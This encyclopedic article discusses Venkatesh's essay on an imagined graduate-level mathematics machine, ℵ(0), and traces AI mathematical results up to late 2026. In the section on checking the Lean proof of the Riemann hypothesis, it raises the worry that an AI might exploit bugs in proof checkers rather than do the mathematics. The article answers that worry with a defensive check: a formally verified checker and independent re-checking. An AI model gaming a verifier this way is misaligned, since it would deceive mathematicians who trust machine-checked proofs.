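# Akshay Venkatesh's essay "Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research"

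## The essay and the machine it imagines

"Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research" is an eight-page essay by the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh. Venkatesh asks what would happen to mathematics if a machine learned the subject up to graduate level and every mathematician could use it. He had circulated the essay by 2022, and the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed it in April 2024. Most of his argument concerns how the machine would affect mathematicians, specifically the ways they agree on which results are important and the specialised concepts they share for thinking and talking about those results.

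Venkatesh is a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In 2018 he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for work that combined number theory with dynamics, topology and representation theory. The Fields Institute's *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022) calls him one of the "great connectors" in mathematics.

### From a symposium in Toronto to the Bulletin

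The Fields Institute, a research centre in Toronto, has held a yearly symposium since 2012 in honour of a recent Fields medalist, normally on that person's own mathematics. Skuse reports in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that when Venkatesh's turn came, he said "We have enough math talks" and asked for a meeting on how technology was affecting the field. The meeting, "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research", took place on October 17–19, 2022. It included only one mathematics talk, a public lecture on entropy by Venkatesh himself.

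In *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, a blog post from the week before the meeting, Woit (2022) reported that colleagues mostly wondered why the participants weren't proving theorems instead. The participants were more enthusiastic, and Michael Harris, a number theorist who had helped to organise the event, collected their impressions afterwards in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (Harris 2022). About half of them joined by video. They included computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians, too many of whom, Harris admits, were number theorists. Most participants took up points from Venkatesh's essay, so it had a body of commentary before any journal printed it. The abstract of one talk, the Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, is fairly typical in treating the essay as an account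 of how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach consensus.

The Bulletin then gathered papers on the same theme and published them in its April and July 2024 issues. *A Note from the Chief Editor* (Adem, 2024) lists six guest editors, including Harris and Venkatesh. It introduces the collection with a recent result from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, whose program solved geometry problems at the level of an international school contest. Venkatesh's essay is on pages 203 to 210 of volume 61, number 2 (DOI 10.1090/bull/1834). It was already online in February, when Chambert-Loir (2024), in *Bulletin of the AMS issue*, posted a list of the available papers to a chat forum for users of proof-checking software.

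The essay is older than its printed date suggests. Woit, writing in October 2022, says that Venkatesh wrote it "last year", which would mean 2021. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives the more specific date of February 2022. Both may be right, since Woit could have meant the previous academic year, which included February 2022. Either way, Venkatesh wrote the essay before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

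The machine with a graduate education was hypothetical when Venkatesh wrote about it. In the autumn of 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, commented under Woit's post that the best language models were on track to master school mathematics. Aaronson thought contest problems would come next, with research one step beyond that, or perhaps two or three. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told the symposium's participants about a system that translated contest problems from English into a language a computer could check. It succeeded a quarter of the time, and Davis explained that even 20% on elementary problems could count as impressive. By the time Venkatesh's essay appeared, the next article in the journal, *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2024), surveyed large language models as a matter of course. Venkatesh returned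 to the subject in a longer essay, *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), and in July 2026 joined a panel on AI-generated proofs for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2026).

### A graduate education overnight

Venkatesh calls the machine ℵ(0), or Alephzero. Aleph is the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, and mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the smallest infinity, the size of the set of whole numbers. The name is also a pun on AlphaZero, a game-playing program.

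Venkatesh imagines that ℵ(0) teaches itself school and college mathematics, then works through every exercise in Springer's Graduate Texts in Mathematics, a long series of textbooks for new doctoral students. "The next morning" it is released, and "mathematicians download its children and run them with our own computing resources". He then asks, "What happens next – in the subsequent decade, say?"

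Textbook exercises mostly have known answers, so ℵ(0) has proved no new theorems when it arrives. But it has done the exercises in every field, which no human has, and much research consists of noticing that a tool from one field works in another. The speed of its arrival also matters, because the mathematicians in the essay get a fully trained machine all at once, whereas real technologies arrive in bad early versions that a profession can get used to.

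In Venkatesh's thought experiment, mathematicians can download the machine and run copies on their own computers, so no company controls their access to it. Access has since become a contentious issue, and several contributors to the Bulletin collection feared it would be more restricted. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, told Skuse that research might come to depend on large funding for supercomputers, and that university departments might struggle to compete with technology firms and military agencies. Leaving this problem out lets Venkatesh consider how the machine's abilities would change mathematics, separately from the effects of who owns it.

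The setup leaves vague how good ℵ(0) would be at research. In Harris's collection, the mathematician Maia Fraser recalls that Ochigame raised this at the symposium and broke the machine's possible abilities into steps: verifying existing proofs, finding new proofs that people easily understand, and finding new proofs that they cannot easily understand. The profession would lose little more than some refereeing work to a machine that could only verify proofs, but a machine at the last step would leave it with theorems that nobody could explain. DeDeo's *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) allows for the whole range, crediting the machine with "human or post-human capacities".

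Venkatesh does not require the machine to prove things. In a passage that Gamburd quotes, Venkatesh considers "alien insight without proof". Physicists have long supplied mathematicians with unproved insights, "and with less electricity consumed", so he finds the prospect less strange than it sounds.

### What ℵ(0) owes to AlphaZero

DeepMind presented AlphaZero in 2017. The program started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and no human games. It played against itself, using a neural network to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning, and a search procedure to look ahead from the current position. It then used the results of the games to correct the network, which improved its play, and after enough rounds it was stronger than any human player. Like AlphaZero, ℵ(0) learns without a teacher and goes from beginner to expert in far less time than a person would need.

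ℵ(0) resembles AlphaZero only up to a point. DeDeo, a cognitive scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as trained on the rules of mathematical deduction, as AlphaZero was on the rules of Go. This description leaves out the textbooks, in which people wrote the exercises and chose the definitions. A program that started from bare logic might never arrive at the notion of a group (the standard way to describe symmetry), or have any reason to study it. Venkatesh's machine has covered all the usual notions by its first morning, so it can at least begin by communicating with mathematicians in their own terms.

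The number theorist Peter Sarnak doubts that games are a good guide to mathematics. According to Gamburd, Sarnak lists three differences: the universe of mathematics is infinite, its rules are "god given" whereas people invented those of chess, and its theory is undecidable, meaning that no mechanical procedure can settle every statement. There is also a practical difference, since every game of Go gave AlphaZero a result to learn from, whereas someone has to judge whether an attempted proof is right.

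### Formal proof, Lean and the Olympiad

Software can now do much of that judging. An ordinary published proof mixes prose with symbols and omits steps that the author expects an expert to fill in. A formal proof spells out those steps in a precise logical language so that a computer can check each one. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. DeDeo compares the checking, which is purely mechanical, to making sure that the parentheses in a formula balance. While working through beginners' exercises in arithmetic, DeDeo noticed how different the proof assistant felt from pen and paper, which "will accept all sorts of nonsense". The software rejected a bad step as soon as it was typed. A user can postpone a difficult step by entering the keyword "sorry".

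The most relevant proof assistant here is Lean. Leo de Moura of Microsoft Research started it in about 2014, and it worked "pretty well" by 2017, according to a guest on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022). By the time of the symposium, its users had built a library of roughly a million lines of formal mathematics, according to the Fields Institute's *Abstract Formalities*, the abstract of a talk by the mathematician Johan Commelin. Commelin was slightly impatient with ℵ(0) and argued that formalisation was already bringing benefits, whatever the hypothetical machine might one day do to the community. The main example was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Commelin and others used Lean to check a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze, who, like Venkatesh, is a Fields medalist.

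Commelin also acknowledged that Lean only checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, and a person still has to make sure that the definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean. The theorem is that certain objects, called Ext groups, are zero. If somebody had defined Ext groups to be zero, Lean would have accepted the proof, even though it would have been worthless.

With that reservation, a proof assistant provides an automatic test of success in mathematics, as the final score does in Go. Gamburd writes of present-day AI that a proof either passes or fails Lean's check, so a program can learn from millions of attempts without a human judge. In 2022 this was still largely unrealized. Aaronson described the choice developers then faced. If they worked in Lean, they could discover every mistake, but they had far less material to train on. Ordinary English offered plenty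 of material, but the models wrote confident arguments with the errors of a first-year student. Aaronson added that even when a model got an argument entirely right, "in some sense it doesn't know it has".

The other common benchmark in this debate is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Its problems are convenient for testing machines because they are new every year and require little theory but a lot of ingenuity. AI systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, as Harris notes in Boston Review. The IMO differs from the test ℵ(0) passes in the essay, since a contestant can win gold without having heard of most of the material in the Springer textbooks, and students who have worked through many of those books may still do very badly on Olympiad problems.

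### A conditional question

Venkatesh introduces ℵ(0) without giving a date for its arrival or a probability that it will arrive at all. He asks what would follow if it did, so a reader who thinks the machine impossible can still follow the reasoning and dispute it. Aaronson was more willing to forecast. He wrote in 2022 that models that think aloud like a mathematician and reliably catch their own mistakes could become routine within a decade, and that nobody should be confident that they won't.

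DeDeo defends imagined futures like Venkatesh's as "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for thought experiments that draw out what people already believe. Mathematicians seldom have to say why one theorem matters more than another, and a machine that could prove either on request would force them to. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney who spoke at the symposium, wrote for Harris's collection that the technology world likes to ask what will happen, while people at the meeting kept returning to what mathematicians want to happen. Venkatesh's "suppose" leaves much more room for that second question than a forecast would.

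Venkatesh deliberately sets aside the possibility that ℵ(0) might "enter mathematical realms that are essentially beyond our comprehension", which the essay likens to a tree falling in an unpopulated forest. Gamburd thinks this restriction is right, given that Venkatesh cared only about the effect on humans. But Gamburd was writing just after OpenAI had released, in September 2026, a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Lean had checked the proof, nobody had publicly said that they had read it in full, and it had reached a prize committee. Gamburd describes this as a tree falling in a forest where people still live. Humans can presumably read this proof, as Gamburd grants, and the unreadable ones are still to come. When they come, somebody will have to decide whether they earn a prize and whether other mathematicians may build on them. Those are effects on humans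 of the kind Venkatesh set out to trace.

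## How far AI systems now match the imagined machine

After the Toronto symposium, Ernest Davis sent the other participants a list of what machine learning could do for mathematics as of autumn 2022, which Harris printed in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*. The theorem prover on the list came from Meta, whose researchers had described it that May. It took a statement already written in formal language and searched for a proof with a technique similar to AlphaZero's, and it could solve some Olympiad problems. A separate system translated contest problems from English into formal language with a 25% success rate, so the two combined would have failed on three-quarters of the problems before the search for a proof began.

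Davis also listed neural networks that could do symbolic integration, though he did not expect them to replace ordinary mathematical software soon. Other networks on his list had helped Geordie Williamson and colleagues guess theorems about knots and representations. Davis classed that work as experimental mathematics, the decades-old practice of computing many examples and looking for patterns. He saw little evidence that machine learning would acquire all of a mathematician's other skills, such as choosing a fruitful conjecture, because it needed large amounts of data and clear measures of success.

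In a comment under *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Scott Aaronson estimated that reliable mathematical reasoning would take about a decade to become routine. Once a program could handle any problem as well as an Olympiad gold medalist, he wrote, "meat-based theorem provers" would have to rely on their superior taste. In the same thread, the mathematician Will Sawin suggested that an unreliable language model could serve as a "babbler" that produced true and false ideas together, provided that another part of the system checked them.

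### Competition problems

Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad with two programs. AlphaProof, which had learned to find proofs in Lean by trial and error, worked on all the problems except geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry in a specialised symbolic language. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), gives their score as 28 points out of 42, which is worth four complete solutions out of six. But human experts had first translated the problems into formal language, the step that failed three times in four on Davis's list. The programs also had more time than the students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours. According to DeepMind, the programs solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others.

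A year later, neither concession remained. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tried a general-purpose language model on the 2025 problems, though only Google took part officially. Both models scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Google's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the four and a half hours, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*. OpenAI's model worked through the same two sessions without tools or internet access, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said in a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

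Since there was no formal proof to check, people had to mark the answers. The Olympiad certified Google's result, and VentureBeat quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. GDN Online reported that OpenAI relied on three former medalists to mark its answers.

The score rose by only seven points from 2024, but the method changed greatly. Aaronson had noted that models working in English made freshman errors. Less than three years later, their successors made few enough errors to win gold without Lean. Developers went back to Lean for research problems, where the proofs soon became too long for anyone to mark.

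### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

If *n* points in the plane are arranged in a suitable square grid, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The model worked autonomously, according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026*, and Sawin, by then at Princeton, refined the result. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this was the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous open problem.

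Like the disproof, most of the machines' successes were counterexamples, as Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, observed in August. Gamburd quotes his explanation that the machines had "wide knowledge" and tried many approaches that a person would dismiss as unlikely to work. This method suits a conjecture like Erdős's, because one family of arrangements is enough to refute it.

The next famous result was also a counterexample, but a far more elaborate one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. One was the long-standing question of whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions always stays smooth. Only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved before 2026. On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can "blow up". In the example, a vortex spirals inward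 and stretches, and its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time.

OpenAI had started only a week earlier. On September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers set an internal model to work on those still open, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company described this model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it was then selling to the public. The model ran as roughly 10,000 agents, meaning copies that work on their own and send one another messages. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The written proof was 166 pages long and the Lean version 616,000 lines.

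OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison made a rough estimate from the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the agents produced. There were about 300 billion, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price. The agents used the rest on the other problems OpenAI had chosen, including the Riemann hypothesis, which they did not prove.

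People contributed to the result during the run, but they contributed more before it. During the run, OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between groups of agents. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating", TechSpot reported. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but directed by the company's mathematicians. Before the run, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singular solutions of simpler fluid equations with pencil and paper. In August, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster extended that work considerably with machine assistance. Gamburd writes that the machine assembled OpenAI's strategy "from a human program". Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes in November.

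The 88 hours therefore cover the last stage of a longer effort. The speed is still remarkable, because specialists had known of the human programme for years without finishing it.

### October and November 2026

In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to Williams. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a Lean version that was ready the day after the models found the argument. The theorem implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central conjectures of analysis, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn, and human mathematicians had settled it in three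 dimensions only in 2025. Because local smoothing is a general theorem rather than a counterexample, Gowers's description of the machines' successes was already out of date.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, would also be a general theorem if proved. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to locate, all lie on a single line in the complex plane. Their positions determine how closely one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In August 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported a new result on a related question as "the unintended byproduct" of the request. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis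 itself was no closer to a solution than a week before.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his accompanying letter, which describes in unusual detail what he and Claude each did. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

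His fairly technical example gives some idea of what the model contributed. The proof is based on an argument Stepanov used for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity can be detected by differentiating the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. They applied the lifts in a chain, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same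 claim about a larger family of functions.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. He said it was more than 250,000 pages long (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Nobody could referee a proof of that length in the usual way, so confidence in the theorem depends on how well Lean's users checked the code. They certified it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how.

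Alpöge might have proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues stress this limitation of formal proof, and Johan Commelin had made the same point about his own project in 2022. But the formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the library Lean's users share, and number theorists had vetted it. Volunteers isolated that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves and got the same result.

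The other danger was a fault in Lean itself. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had never seen one do this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, that came with a formal proof of its reliability. The volunteers ran the Riemann proof through con-leche and a second checker with the same kind of guarantee, as well as Lean's official checker and several that outsiders had written in different programming languages. All of them accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore have "full confidence" in the proof, although mathematicians have barely begun to read it.

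Four days later OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best point in a region bounded by flat faces. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of such a region are joined by a fairly short path along the edges, with a length bounded by a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai 2026) reports the disproof, which Lean has checked. The simplex method, the classic algorithm that moves from corner to corner, can therefore need a very long path on some regions, however well it chooses its edges. The other result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the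 numbers have.

### Graduate-level competence

ℵ(0) qualifies by doing textbook exercises. A system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is well beyond that stage, so it hardly matters whether it has done every exercise in the Springer series. Such a system also has something like ℵ(0)'s breadth. Alpöge describes the proof as bringing all of number theory together, and as a student he had not imagined that it would need so much mathematics from so many places.

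However, AI systems are less evenly competent than the essay suggests. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, written just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Matt Baker said that his notebooks held dozens of problems the public models could not solve, and that he could easily think of harder ones. Models may have solved some of the problems in his notebooks since September. Baker had nonetheless used AI to prove new theorems, and he expected it to become at least as creative as the best mathematicians before long. Jiang and colleagues warn against placing contest scores, formalisation projects and research results on one scale, and the record supports this warning. Successors to the models that failed on problem 6 in 2025 settled Navier–Stokes 14 months later, which nobody could have predicted from the scores.

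### Self-teaching

Developers train current language models on huge quantities of human writing, and Jiang and colleagues describe models trained further on mathematical papers, web pages and code. Additional training rewards the models for correct answers, which a proof checker can check. AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs in Lean, was closer to AlphaZero in method than were the general-purpose models that outperformed it at the Olympiad a year later.

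Gamburd describes a stricter standard proposed by Peter Sarnak, the "AlphaZero Test". The prover is given the Ramanujan conjecture in its original wording, without any other human mathematics, and has to decide whether it is true. The conjecture concerns the size of the terms in a particular sequence of whole numbers, and its known proof depends on a large body of later theory. Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail on this and on most other theorems whose proofs depend on such theories. The results of 2026 do not test his prediction, because the systems that produced them had already learned the theories from human writing.

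But ℵ(0) could not take Sarnak's test either, since it starts with the Springer textbooks. The real systems are closer to Venkatesh's machine here than its name implies, because both build on what people have written. The real systems also relied on research already in progress, such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme and Alpöge's own combination of ideas, whereas ℵ(0) starts with only those textbooks.

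### Access

Venkatesh imagines mathematicians downloading the machine and running it themselves, and this is the part of the essay furthest from reality. The model that settled Navier–Stokes was not available outside OpenAI, and the version of Claude that produced the August result had not been released. Mathematicians can download other models, but the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Even if the leading models could be downloaded, no mathematics department could afford the several million dollars it takes to run 10,000 agents. Baker fears a future in which access to expensive computing determines who can do research at the frontier.

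Most mathematicians use AI as customers of AI companies. Many, perhaps most, are coming to rely on the companies' leading models for research, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. They can freely download the output. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own machines within a day of its release, but they could not have rerun the process that found it.

### Speed

Venkatesh's imagined machine, ℵ(0), arrives overnight. Real AI systems improved in stages, beginning with the unreliable translator of 2022, and took until 2025 to reach Olympiad gold. Aaronson's decade would have ended in 2032. After the Olympiad gold, advances came much faster, with exactly six months between the unit distance result and the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz notes that the timeline in Alpöge's letter is even shorter. It runs from OpenAI's announcement about Stepanov's method on October 6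 to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on November 16.

The early versions gave people surprisingly little warning. Williams reports that forecasters with good records, surveyed in 2026, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao, who has worked with AI more than most mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Just before the announcement, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. When a user asked Claude itself for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

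Venkatesh asks about the decade after the machine arrives, and mathematicians have seen very little of it. That decade began less than a year and a half ago if ℵ(0) arrived with the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025, or two weeks ago if it arrived with the Riemann hypothesis.

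## How mathematicians decide what matters, and what automation does to it

Mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. They also agree fairly well about which theorems are important, although they have no rule for deciding. Venkatesh's central argument is about these judgements of importance. Mathematicians judge a theorem partly by how hard it was to prove, and they give status to the people who prove the hard ones, so ℵ(0) would upset their judgements simply by making hard proofs easy to produce.

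### Difficulty and status

Physicists can defend quantum theory by pointing to the transistor, as DeDeo remarks in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*. Pure mathematicians have fewer products to point to, so they depend more on a shared sense of which problems are worth working on. In a 1947 passage that Woit quotes in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, John von Neumann warned that a subject far from its sources in experience could split into "a multitude of insignificant branches" unless people with exceptional taste guided it.

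Colleagues, referees and hiring committees work out this shared sense case by case. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, gives two examples from his career in applied mathematics. Discussion of one paper was largely about whether to split the theory from the application, and discussion of the other was about whether to write the argument in terms of probability or differential equations. Nobody questioned the proofs in either case.

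A problem's difficulty gives these people firmer evidence to judge by. If able mathematicians have failed at a problem for decades, whoever solves it has probably found a new idea that will probably be useful elsewhere. A committee can draw that conclusion without following the proof. It can also conclude that the solver is very good, which helps when it has to choose among two hundred applicants for one job.

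The mathematician David Bessis harshly criticizes the results in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Geordie Williamson said after the Toronto symposium that he had never really thought of status as a driving force in mathematics until he read Venkatesh's essay.

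With ℵ(0), mathematicians could no longer infer from a theorem's difficulty that its proof contains new ideas. The machine might prove a famous conjecture by combining known methods in a way that nobody had the patience to try, and then fifty years of failed attempts would reveal little about what the proof contains. Nor could mathematicians infer that whoever proved a hard theorem was talented, since anyone can download the machine. Some theorems would keep their value. People will want an efficient algorithm for linear programming whoever or whatever finds it. The theorems most likely to lose value are those that mathematicians prized mainly because they were hard, and nobody has much reason to ask which ones those are until a machine proves them.

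### Conservation of difficulty

DeDeo left the symposium with a heuristic called "conservation of difficulty", which he thought he had heard from Venkatesh. If a lemma lets you prove things you don't deserve to, the lemma is probably wrong. Suppose a student finds a short lemma about prime numbers and uses it to settle, in half a page, a conjecture that specialists have failed to settle for decades. An experienced reader will suspect the lemma before checking its proof. The difficulty has to appear somewhere, and if it isn't in the half page, it should be in the proof of the lemma.

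DeDeo points out that machines don't need this heuristic. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program that uses a false lemma can derive something absurd, such as 0 = 1, which is easier to spot than a theorem that took too little work to prove. A proof assistant would have rejected the false lemma anyway.

DeDeo wondered what part the heuristic plays in forming mathematicians' taste. It may direct their attention. When a hard theorem becomes easy and nobody can find a mistake, mathematicians look for where the difficulty went, and they often find it in a clever definition or new notation that everyone then uses. But ℵ(0) can prove a theorem by an enormous search. A mathematician looking for the difficulty might then find only a long calculation, and would learn much less about which ideas deserve attention.

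### The example of Zilber–Pink

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture. A simpler problem illustrates the idea. The equation *x* + *y* = 1 has infinitely many solutions in complex numbers, but only two in which *x* and *y* are both roots of unity, numbers that give 1 when raised to some positive whole-number power. The equation *xy* = 1 has infinitely many solutions of that kind because it is compatible with multiplication, the operation that defines roots of unity. In general, a curve should contain infinitely many special points only if there is a structural reason. The André–Oort conjecture makes a similar claim about Shimura varieties, a family of geometric spaces that matter in number theory. The broader Zilber–Pink conjecture includes André–Oort as a special case.

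Number theorists have approached these problems one case at a time. Jonathan Pila and Umberto Zannier devised a general strategy in 2008, but applying it to a new family of spaces takes new arithmetic, and Pila, Ananth Shankar and Tsimerman completed the proof of André–Oort only in 2021. Meanwhile, people wrote theses and papers on particular cases. Each was worth publishing because it was progress towards the full conjecture, and specialists learned which obstacles were serious and whose methods were good by working on them.

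If ℵ(0) proved Zilber–Pink in general, every remaining case would immediately become a corollary, and a student halfway through proving one would no longer have a thesis. The methods used for these cases might still be useful elsewhere, but the mathematicians who developed them would have to justify them by that usefulness rather than as progress on the conjecture.

A general proof by a person would also make the remaining cases redundant, and mathematicians would celebrate it. They would then move to the next problem, which might occupy them for another twenty years. With ℵ(0) available, the next problem may not last a week, leaving much less time for a community to form around it. There is evidence that this is already affecting people's choices. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a young mathematician who finds it harder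 to justify small steps towards a theory when AI has "bashed out" the problem meant to test the theory.

The loss also affects motivation. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine (2026) that he sees truth and beauty when he steps back from his work, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". A machine's proof of Zilber–Pink would leave the truth and perhaps the beauty intact, but it would remove the contest that motivates someone like Tsimerman day to day.

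### Whether taste is a human reserve

At the symposium, Gowers argued against the idea that people could keep a role by deciding which theorems are worth proving while machines prove them. According to his abstract, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* (Fields Institute), a program that cannot tell interesting statements from boring ones "will be extremely limited in what it can prove". A long proof passes through many intermediate statements, and a program could derive infinitely many true statements along the way, nearly all of which lead nowhere. The program therefore needs some sense of which statements are promising, and that sense is much of what mathematicians mean by taste.

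Gowers and Venkatesh agree that how interesting a statement is depends a lot on objective features of how it fits into the rest of mathematics. A machine could learn to recognise these features. Peter Shor, commenting under Woit's post, suggested one: good research in one field often turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs. Another commenter, Eric Lehman, drew the uncomfortable conclusion that a machine familiar with every field might have better taste than any person.

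The Riemann proof supports Gowers's view of taste within a proof, because Claude had to pick its chain of theta lifts out of a vast number of useless constructions. It is weaker evidence about whether machines can choose their own problems, since people agreed on the importance of the Riemann hypothesis long before computers existed.

Lehalle thinks that machines cannot find important new problems by themselves. He argues that a formal system can only generate questions in concepts it already has, and that these questions are effectively solved if answering them takes no effort. This may be true of a program confined to a fixed formal language, but it is less convincing for language models, which learn from ordinary mathematical prose and can propose new definitions. Gowers's argument seems to require only that they propose definitions well enough to complete a proof, which they evidently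 do.

Even so, a machine with excellent taste would not settle what mathematicians should care about. If it predicted that a theorem would have many applications, mathematicians could still prefer to work on one with few.

### Values that have already changed

Ochigame (2023) questions whether mathematicians ever had a fixed set of values for ℵ(0) to disturb. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* starts from the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between the ideal of a Cartesian proof, which a reader can eventually hold in mind all at once, and that of a Leibnizian proof, in which a reader can check every line mechanically. Mathematicians have long used a mixture of the two, and the mixture has shifted.

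As proofs grew longer, mathematicians relaxed the Cartesian ideal. They came to accept proofs that a reader could follow only one part at a time, and later proofs whose parts only separate groups of specialists understood. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, to fewer than two thousand cases and had a computer check them. To accept that proof, mathematicians had to settle for understanding the strategy and the program. Many were uneasy, and mathematicians still tend to call a proof elegant when it is closer to the Cartesian ideal. DeDeo adds that once the inelegant proof existed, people were less keen to look for a human one.

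Ochigame predicted that if a largely automated search ever proved an important theorem in a way nobody could follow, mathematicians would debate intensely whether trust in the programs was enough. The Riemann proof is close to this case, although Alpöge steered part of the work. Lean's users settled whether the proof was correct, but running more checkers will not settle how much credit it deserves.

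Much of what mathematicians know about value is also tacit. They learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. In a talk at the symposium, summarised by the Fields Institute, Ochigame gave the example of "folklore", unpublished results that circulate among specialists. Ochigame expects partial automation to keep changing how much tacit knowledge people need and what they use it for. This complicates Gowers's case, because a machine that learns taste from published work may miss unpublished knowledge. It would still learn a good deal, since published papers show which problems people chose.

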